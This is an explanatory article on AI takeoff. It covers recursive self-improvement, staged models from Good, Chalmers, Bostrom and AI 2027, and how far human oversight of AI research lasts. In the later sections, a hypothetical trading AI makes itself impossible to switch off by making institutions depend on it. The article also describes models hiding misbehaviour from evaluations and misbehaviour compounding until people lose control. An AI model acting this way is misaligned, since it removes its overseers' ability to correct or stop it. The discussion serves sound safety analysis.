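# Stages and thresholds in AI takeoff: when human oversight of self-improvement stops being effective

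## What are takeoff, self-improvement and oversight?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It has not happened and may never happen. The term applies whether the transition is slow or fast. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow version in which AI reaches average human intelligence but some people stay ahead of it for another fifty years. They use that time to test the machines' programming and build institutions for cooperating with them. Others expect the transition to take a few years, or months.

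The case for a fast takeoff rests mostly on AI systems doing AI research. For most of the field's history, people designed the systems, tested them and decided what to build next. If the systems take over that work, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and the people nominally in charge would have less time and knowledge to check it.

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design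 all later machines, and said he was in no position to guess what principles they would devise.

Good wanted this to happen. His paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (as quoted in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper). Later writers often drop this condition. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), for example, ends the quotation at "ever make". The omission matters because, under Good's condition, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself.

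Good's argument also has a gap, because its premises can all hold without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the next improvement is worth 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why real progress might follow this pattern: new ideas get harder to find, or the loop stalls while it waits for something else, such as chips or data. Whether gains shrink or grow from one round to the next is an empirical question that Good's reasoning can't settle.

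The argument also doesn't require a machine as capable as his. A system that was very good at AI research could start the same loop even if it was very bad at other things, such as diplomacy. A system somewhat worse than human researchers can still help them.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term broadly, for cases ranging from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Ord includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones from scratch, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. His early examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks.

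In its full sense, which is much narrower, the term means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human work. The AI company Anthropic uses it this way in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, and judges that "We are not there yet". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the same year that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). The two statements are compatible because Amodei was talking about AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, while the essay was about AI doing the job alone.

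People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for fully autonomous growth. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic essay, has distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds. Two people who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore disagree only about the definition.

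Full self-improvement need not be fast, either. In Cunningham's collection of definitions, the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first moment when machines can keep a field going without people, "painstakingly limping along by themselves". An AI that had only just reached adequacy in AI research would count as fully self-improving, but it might well make slower progress than people and machines had made together the month before.

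### What AI researchers do

A present-day AI model consists largely of an enormous array of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good answers. Training uses a huge amount of computing power, or "compute", and is only one part of building a model.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new technique might improve performance or why a model behaves oddly. They write and debug the code for an experiment and collect or generate the data. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and researchers have to watch it for signs of failure and intervene, often by rule of thumb. They then test the model, interpret the results, and decide what to try next.

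AI has not taken over these tasks evenly. Anthropic asks each of its new models to make the same small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But a human has already set the goal and the scoring method for that exercise, and as of June 2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps when Claude had to choose the goal. So "AI does the research" can mean that AI writes and runs nearly everything while people pick the questions, or that it picks the questions too.

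### Software gains and hardware gains

AI can improve because chips get better or more numerous, or because people or AI systems find better ways to use the chips they have. These software gains can come from algorithms, data, code and the way a company organises its research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

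Software loops are faster because they don't require building anything physical. If an AI system designs a better chip, a factory must make it and a construction crew must build somewhere to house it before any AI can run on it. This typically takes years, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A software improvement can go back into the research process almost at once.

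How soon an improvement can be used depends on what kind it is. Ord's list of possible self-improvement loops ranges from new tools for chip-making to changes in a model's harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and instructions. A better harness can go into use the same day. A better recipe for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, has to wait for the next training run, which can take three months or more.

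Ord calls the length of one round of a loop its generation time, and differences in it compound. Suppose two loops each make AI 10% better per round, but a round takes a month in one and three years in the other. After three years, the slow loop has improved AI by 10%, while the fast one has completed 36 rounds and multiplied AI's ability by about 31. Real gains are unlikely to stay at 10% for 36 rounds, but the example shows why people worry about software first.

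A software-driven intelligence explosion would be a dramatic, AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that came from software, without more or better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues use "dramatic" to mean that years of advances are compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" more strictly, as a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects to see this outside a mathematical model.

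But software progress depends on hardware. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and some of the best ideas help much more at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones otherwise. Some of the progress credited to better software may therefore have depended on a rapidly growing supply of chips, and nobody has seen how software progresses without that growth.

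### Oversight

Oversight is people's ability to understand what AI systems do, judge it, correct it and stop it. Published definitions differ slightly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the capacity to "understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain, and interrupt". The distinctions between these abilities matter for takeoff because people can lose one and keep the others.

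People can keep approving work after they stop understanding it in detail. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A researcher in that position can still run tests, reject bad results and shut down an experiment, so the oversight looks intact from outside. Bodkin and colleagues think approval of this kind is meaningless, which seems too strong for work that a test can settle. A researcher who doesn't understand a program can still see that it gives the same output as before in half the time.

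Judging gets hard where no such test exists. An honest model and a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour may produce the same answers in an evaluation. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills involved. Researchers have made progress on it in limited settings, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

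People can also know exactly what is wrong with a model and be unable to correct it. In ordinary software, an engineer finds the faulty line and changes it. A trained model's behaviour comes from its many adjusted numbers, so if it flatters users, there is no single line to change. If a flaw in AI-written training code gets into a model and someone notices, the remedy may be to train the model again, at great expense.

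Of the forms of oversight, stopping requires the least knowledge. In a 1951 passage quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A caretaker could do that, but stopping also requires access, authority and, in a competitive industry, other people's agreement. According to Anthropic's essay, one company could halt its own work immediately, but that would mostly change who is in front. A meaningful halt would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and to verify that the others had.

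Laws tend to specify particular abilities that overseers should have. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, though Bodkin and colleagues find that it poorly specifies how deep this understanding must be.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues use "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and more decisions for people to review. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them around the clock, which human employees would not accept. A gap can also arise when a company has the staff and tools for proper review but skips it to save time.

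### Four thresholds

In Good's story a single machine arrives and everything changes together. Discussions of takeoff still tend to speak of "the threshold" as if there were one. There are at least four, and each concerns something different:

- AI reaches some stated level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, speak of "R&D automatability" when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might go on employing people after that, whether from habit or because the law requires it.
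- AI supplies most of the improvement in AI. This is about who does the work, whatever anyone could do in principle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also divided takeoff into stages, calls the point where a system's own actions become the main source of its improvement the crossover.
- Progress feeds on itself. AI improves at an accelerating rate even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the boundary where each gain in research ability yields enough extra productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next gain, and no particular level of intelligence marks that spot. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 had the feedback still too weak, though strengthening.
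- People can no longer understand or stop what happens. This depends on staffing, law and how much the rest of society has come to rely on the systems, as well as on the AI.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. A company employs 400 researchers. In 2031 its newest system matches the senior staff on every research task anyone thinks to give it, the level of ability the company had been watching for. But the system costs so much to run that people still do most of the work. Running costs then drop, and in 2033 AI accounts for more than half of the improvement in the next model. Progress still stays steady, because every experiment has to wait for the same chips.

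Suppose that in 2034 the last team that understands an AI system's training code moves to other jobs. Managers now approve new versions based on test scores, and hospitals and payment networks depend on the system so heavily that the board can't practically switch it off. In 2036 the system works out how to learn from tiny experiments what used to take big ones, and each improvement then leads to a larger one without new chips or staff. A regulator who had planned to step in when progress sped up would be acting two years after effective oversight ended.

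## What stages have been proposed between human-level AI and superintelligence?

The regulator in that example watched for one change and missed an earlier one. Anyone who wants to act during a takeoff has to choose what to watch, and the best-known models of takeoff suggest different things. The older models rank machines by general intelligence, while newer ones define stages by which parts of AI research AI can do and which parts people still do.

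### Levels of intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the simplest scale in *The Singularity* (2010). "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues separately for three premises that connect these levels: people will build AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. For the first, he argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

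The step to AI+ depends on how people built the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't obviously extendible, since nobody knows how to conceive children who will reliably be geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. With machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI came from machine learning, so the premise that human-level AI will come from an extendible method looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

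The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ is a more careful version of Good's. Each machine builds a successor that exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, and after enough rounds the gains add up to superintelligence. This works only if a more intelligent machine is also a proportionately better designer of machines. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and thinks it is the most promising target for critics. It fails if gains shrink from round to round, or if greater intelligence doesn't bring greater design ability. But it only has to hold until superintelligence is reached, so if 100 rounds are enough, it can fail at round 101 without affecting the conclusion.

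Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, though he says "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. People could therefore halt the sequence at any level without proving Chalmers wrong, but his levels don't show how long they would keep the power to do so.

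Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes four markers. The first, the "human baseline", is what a representative adult can do with the information and tools available in developed countries. The next two are the crossover and the "civilization baseline", where one system matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. The fourth, "strong superintelligence", lies beyond the civilization baseline, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on takeoff.

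Three of these markers concern ability, while the crossover concerns who does the work of improving the system, so the order is not fixed. A system could outthink all of present-day humanity while a much larger industry, with its own AI tools, still did most of that work.

In Bostrom's account, people drive most of the early improvement. A machine near human level attracts interest and money, and it may improve quickly by reading what people have written or by running on more hardware. After the crossover, the machine's own growing ability drives most of its improvement. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would have used easily available text and cheap hardware long before their system reached human level. The history of language models supports the objection, since developers trained them on much of the internet when they were still poor at most jobs.

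Bostrom distinguishes fast takeoffs of minutes to days, moderate ones of months or years, and slow ones of decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The length affects how people can respond, since governments could negotiate a treaty during a slow takeoff but could use only existing treaties during a fast one.

### Milestones in AI research

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. One of its supplements breaks the takeoff into four milestones, the first three of which concern only AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define them by comparison with the staff of a leading AI company:

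- A **superhuman coder** does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. It is also cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget pays for 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. It need not be good at choosing experiments.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same conditions for the whole of AI research, in comparison with the best human researcher.
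- A **superintelligent AI researcher** exceeds the best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the company's median researcher.
- **Superintelligence** passes a similar test on every cognitive task, in comparison with the best professionals anywhere.

Each milestone has a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast a company improves its AI software with and without help from AI. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research achieves what would otherwise take five weeks. The forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes training compute stays fixed.

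| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time to the next milestone if only people did the research (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

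The multiplier for the superhuman coder is low because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding itself would go about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. At this milestone, leading human scientists would direct large teams of AI agents.

To become a superhuman AI researcher, a superhuman coder has to learn the rest of the job. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it most likely (55%) that this takes better training exercises, such as having the AI manage a team that replicates a published paper. They give a 30% chance that it takes a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data, and a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

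The later steps are short only because AI speeds up the research. The step after a superhuman AI researcher would take 19 years at the human pace, but about nine months at 25 times that pace. The multiplier also rises towards 250 during the step, so the median dates for its start and end are only four months apart. If a superhuman AI researcher sped up research by 5 times and the multiplier then stayed there, the step would take nearly four years.

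The forecasters acknowledge that these numbers are mostly informed guesses. Their 80% range for how long the last step would take if only humans did the research is 2.4 years to a million years.

### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added to the scenario in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In a May 2025 update to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland had already moved his forecast for the superhuman coder slightly later.

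The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, made a larger revision in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, mostly because of corrections to the modelling. The old model had left out the rising difficulty of software improvements, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

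The revision also made the "automated coder" its main coding milestone. An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, which is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. The revision added "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The takeoff now has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself and no human researcher is necessary.

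How fast AI acquires research taste has a large effect on the length of the takeoff. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland reported that changing only this estimate in Kokotajlo's version of the model to his own increased the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. By August, the medians in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

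In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of its authors expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive probably in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. However, METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

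By broader measures, AI progress has been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on quantitative measures has been at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their August estimate was 70–90%.

The return to 2027 is also smaller than it looks, because the definition has changed. In the November post, a superhuman AI researcher arrives roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company might make that choice well before it could run 30 times as many AI researchers as it has people, each 30 times as fast as the best of them.

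The dates have moved by years in both directions within twelve months. The order has stayed the same, with coding first, then research judgement, then everything else, but the group builds that order into its models, so the revisions haven't tested it.

### Who sets the direction

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures, which differ mainly in how much of AI development people still do. It gives no dates for them.

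In one scenario, the trend stalls. More data and compute may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity may run short. Even then, Anthropic expects large changes as existing AI spreads, with 100-person companies increasingly able to do the work of 1,000 people. This scenario would give governments the most time to adapt, but Anthropic thinks it is unlikely.

In another scenario, AI does much of the development and the gains compound, while people choose what to research and judge the results. An organisation of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading here. The tasks left to people would limit the pace, and the company has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as AI now produces it. People would still make the important decisions but might not have time to make them well.

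In the remaining scenario, AI builds its own successors. The pace then depends on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to use it, while most of the people involved move to checking and overseeing the work. This is the scenario in which Anthropic is least certain whether the systems would keep acting as their developers intend. The systems might solve that problem themselves, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could also grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

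A company could pass from compounding gains to self-building AI without noticing a clear boundary. Suppose an AI system proposes ten projects at a time, and the company's researchers always pick the one it ranks highest. The researchers still nominally set the direction. Anthropic offers no test for when such a choice has become a formality.

### What the stages measure

None of the four models includes a stage for power, meaning what a system or its owner could force on everyone else. Bostrom discusses it separately, as the "decisive strategic advantage" that a project might gain if it went through takeoff alone. The models differ on when human influence declines.

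| Model | Stages | What the stages measure | Where human influence falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | AI, AI+, AI++ | Ability | No fixed point; people might prevent any step |
| Bostrom | Human baseline, crossover, civilization baseline, strong superintelligence | Ability, except that the crossover measures share of the work | At the crossover, as far as the work of improvement goes; a fast takeoff also leaves little time to respond |
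| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher, superintelligent AI researcher, superintelligence | Ability, with a speed of progress for each stage | At the superhuman AI researcher, when companies no longer need human researchers |
| Anthropic | Trend stalls, gains compound, AI builds its successors | Share of the work, above all who sets the direction | When AI starts to choose the direction as well as do the work |

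In each case, the influence is mostly over research. A government could still order a data centre to close after AI had replaced every researcher there, provided the government knew what was happening and the order worked.

### When ability is uneven

One objection to all these stages is that AI capabilities don't advance along a single scale. A system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so it may have no "human level" to reach.

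The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Bostrom's book on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2014, argued that no small project could outgrow the rest of the world in weeks. He saw intelligence as ability averaged over many mental tasks, which draw on a great many separate skills, so there was no one place to improve it. He compared the idea of a single project inventing superintelligence to a medieval person's idea that one blacksmith might invent industry, which in fact took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. He did expect machines to overtake people eventually, perhaps after centuries.

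Part of this is now out of date. A single training run can make a language model better at coding, mathematics and translation together, so there is now something like a single place to improve many skills. The timescale of centuries also looks much too long. But the gains are still uneven. Anthropic found that Claude is better at running experiments than at choosing goals, and an average across skills can hide such a gap.

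Chalmers anticipated the problem and restated his argument so that it doesn't depend on general intelligence. It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programs can write still better ones. Abilities that correlate with programming will then rise too, though whether a given ability does is a separate question. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is a better candidate than happiness, and that intelligence may correlate with calculation more than with wisdom. On this version, a takeoff could produce machines that far surpass every human programmer but have ordinary judgement.

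Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described on the blog Astral Codex Ten, measures progress by the share of human jobs AI can do, weighted by economic value. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, and that superintelligence would follow within a year. A system that is excellent at law but hopeless at teaching counts as partway there. But the model also ranks every system on a single scale, the compute used to train it, adjusted for better software, and assumes that systems higher on that scale can do more jobs.

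The *AI 2027* milestones deal with the unevenness of AI abilities by leaving most of them out until the final stage. The multipliers also allow for weak spots within research, which is why coding 100 times faster makes research as a whole only 5 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines and vice versa, as a reason not to trust guesses about which skill will come last. This is partly why they allow for the two earliest milestones to arrive together. The final stage, however, covers every cognitive task, so one task that remained hard for AI could delay "superintelligence" for years after AI had taken over all research.

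Bostrom's human baseline has a similar weakness. As another comment under *Superintelligence 6* points out, a machine that matched people in the quality of its thinking would already exceed them in other ways, such as speed. AI might therefore never pass through a merely human-level stage.

A system may not need broad ability to be dangerous. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another guide in the series, Bostrom argued that great strength in a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the reachable universe. He assumed that the system was patient and had no opponents, which leaves out the hardest part. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* describes a case with opponents, in which a stock-trading system arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it on makes them richer. These institutions would then defend it against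 anyone who tried to stop it, even though it was good at little besides finance and had reached none of the stages in these models.

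## When does AI do most of the work of improving itself?

A trading system like that might be impossible to switch off and still need its programmers for every improvement. It would be well short of Bostrom's crossover, the point where a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. Those actions include designing a successor, so the idea also applies to today's models, which help build the next model rather than rewriting themselves.

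### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's account rests on one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour of a good engineer's work counts for more than an hour of a bad engineer's. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence takes. If 100 units of effort are applied each month and each point of intelligence takes 20 units, the system gains 5 points a month. There are no agreed units for any of these quantities, and Bostrom accepts that the relation is only qualitative until someone supplies them.

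The effort comes from the system itself, from the project that is building it, and from the rest of the world, whose published research and better chips the project can use. Call everything from outside the system *c*. Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that the AI spends all its intelligence on improving itself, so that its own effort equals its intelligence, *I*. With *R* for recalcitrance and d*I*/d*t* for the rate at which intelligence changes, the relation becomes

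d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) / *R*

and the crossover comes when *I* exceeds *c*. Bostrom adds that the system's own effort has to dominate in every important kind of improvement. A system that wrote all of its own code, while people made all the improvements to its training data, would not have crossed over.

Setting effort equal to intelligence is a big assumption. METR researchers think the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop is how much a more capable model would speed up the search for better algorithms.

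Growth after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant at some value *k*, then once the AI's own effort is much larger than the outside effort, the equation is close to d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*. The solution is exponential, *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level, so intelligence doubles every 0.69*k* units of time. The crossover itself changes little in this case, because total effort, *c* + *I*, grows at the same percentage rate before and after it.

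If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = 1/*I*, a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain the next point. Ignoring outside effort, we get d*I*/d*t* = *I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 8 months, the next takes 4, then 2, then 1, and the curve reaches infinity at month 16.

Bostrom works through a version of this model that includes outside effort. Before the AI contributes much, people's constant effort doubles its ability every 18 months. By his equation, the first doubling after the crossover takes only 7.5 months, and the AI's ability reaches infinity at month 18. Bostrom also says the system grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, which is slightly off. The equation gives about 260-fold growth by then and a thousandfold at 17.97 months. Most of the growth happens in the last three days, long after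 the model has stopped being believable. Bostrom says the pattern must break down near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

The 18-month figure is roughly the historical pace of improvement in chips and software combined. To infer falling recalcitrance from it, Bostrom has to assume that constant effort could have kept up that pace. In AI, at least, effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If progress depended on that growth, recalcitrance fell more slowly than the model assumes, or didn't fall at all.

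Recalcitrance could also rise. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) models recalcitrance as increasing linearly with intelligence, and intelligence eventually grows by a fixed amount each year. Such a system could be far past the crossover, doing nearly all the work of improving itself, without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's book does discuss rising recalcitrance, contrary to Benthall's claim, and argues that a takeoff could still be fast if effort grew quickly enough to offset a moderate rise.

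### An example with no jump

Suppose outside effort stays at 100 units a month. The AI's own effort starts at 10 units and doubles every six months.

| Month | AI's own effort | Total effort | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| 12 | 40 | 140 | 29% |
| 18 | 80 | 180 | 44% |
| 24 | 160 | 260 | 62% |
| 30 | 320 | 420 | 76% |

The AI's contribution has to grow tenfold to match the outside effort, which takes a little over three doublings, so the crossover comes after about 20 months. People working on the project would have no reason to notice it, because the AI's share rises only from 47% to 50% in the month before and to 53% in the month after.

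Errors in estimating the AI's effort change the crossover date fairly little. If that effort was actually 20 units at the start, the crossover comes only six months earlier. The growth of outside effort matters much more. If outside effort doubles every year, the crossover moves to month 40, and if it doubles every six months, as the AI's does, the crossover never comes. The AI's success brings the crossover nearer, but it also attracts staff and money, which increase outside effort and delay the crossover.

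### Share of the work

In actual research, people and AI depend on each other, so the AI's share of the work, the slowdown without the AI and the slowdown without the people can be three very different numbers. The equation leaves out this dependence because it adds people's effort to the AI's, as if each would be worth just as much without the other. Under that assumption, if an AI did 76% of the work, research would slow by 76% without the AI and by 24% without the people, so measuring the AI's share would be enough to calculate both slowdowns.

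The share is the most natural measure, but it depends on what one counts. The research group Epoch AI has drawn up a list of over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A simple count of automated tasks would give tidying a chart the same weight as choosing the next big training run. Counting code has a similar problem: at Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026 but in August completed only 26% of research and development work with just high-level supervision, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

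Spending is easier to measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to computing, since a company that replaces researchers with AI will spend more on chips and less on salaries. But the level of this share is weak evidence of how much research AI is doing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models in 2024 or earlier, so computing could take more than half of the budget while people still did nearly all the research. A rise in the share could also just mean that the company was running bigger experiments.

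Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. This measure is closer to what Bostrom meant, because it counts improvements rather than activity. Someone still has to decide who produced an advance when a researcher suggested the general idea, an AI system tried 300 versions of it, and one of them worked.

### Removing the AI, or the people

Another approach is to estimate how much progress would slow if either the humans or the AI stopped working. The progress multipliers that Kokotajlo and Lifland use in *AI 2027* measure this for the AI. A multiplier of 2 means that progress would halve without the AI, and a multiplier of 5 means that it would fall by 80%. By this measure, AI starts doing most of the work at a multiplier of 2. The speed-up of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred in November 2026 corresponds to a 41% fall.

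Even if AI research would slow greatly without AI, that doesn't mean AI could do the research alone. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses farming as an example. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work without machines, as medieval peasants did. Without any people, yields would fall by 100%, because no one would operate the tractors. The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive.

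By Cotra's own definition, AI research is fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", but the definition is very demanding by historical standards. In every major sector of the economy, removing all the people has always stopped production completely, so even AI that kept 1% of research going by itself would be new.

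The definition leaves open how long after the firings to measure progress and what counts as progress. Cotra thinks that teams of present-day agents would probably get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, so a measurement after three days could be badly misleading. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at narrow tasks, such as making its own training more efficient, without getting better at most other work. A company could then keep three-quarters of its benchmark progress after the firings but lose most of the progress its customers would notice.

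Nobody is going to run the full experiment, especially at the point where AI could only just do the work without people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a smaller one, in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams attempt the same research tasks. Comparing the mixed teams with the other two groups shows how much is lost by removing the AI and how much by removing the people. If people alone score 20, AI alone 5 and mixed teams 100, removing the AI lowers the score by 80% and removing the people lowers it by 95%. The results would depend heavily on the choice of tasks, because well-defined tasks suit AI working alone, while long and ambiguous ones, which are common in real research, suit collaboration.

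### Amdahl's law

Removing the people can slow research so much because some steps may require them. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the work can't take less time than the steps that nobody has sped up, however fast the other steps become.

Suppose a lab's research projects have ten steps, each of which takes a person one day. If AI learns to do nine of them instantly, a project takes one day instead of ten. Research is then ten times faster, but it still stops without people to do the remaining step.

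| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps that AI does | 90% |
| Project time that people's work takes up | 100% |
| Slowdown without the AI | 90% |
| Slowdown without the people | 100% |

All four figures are correct, so people could cite the 90% figures as evidence that AI does most of the work at this lab, or the others as evidence that it doesn't.

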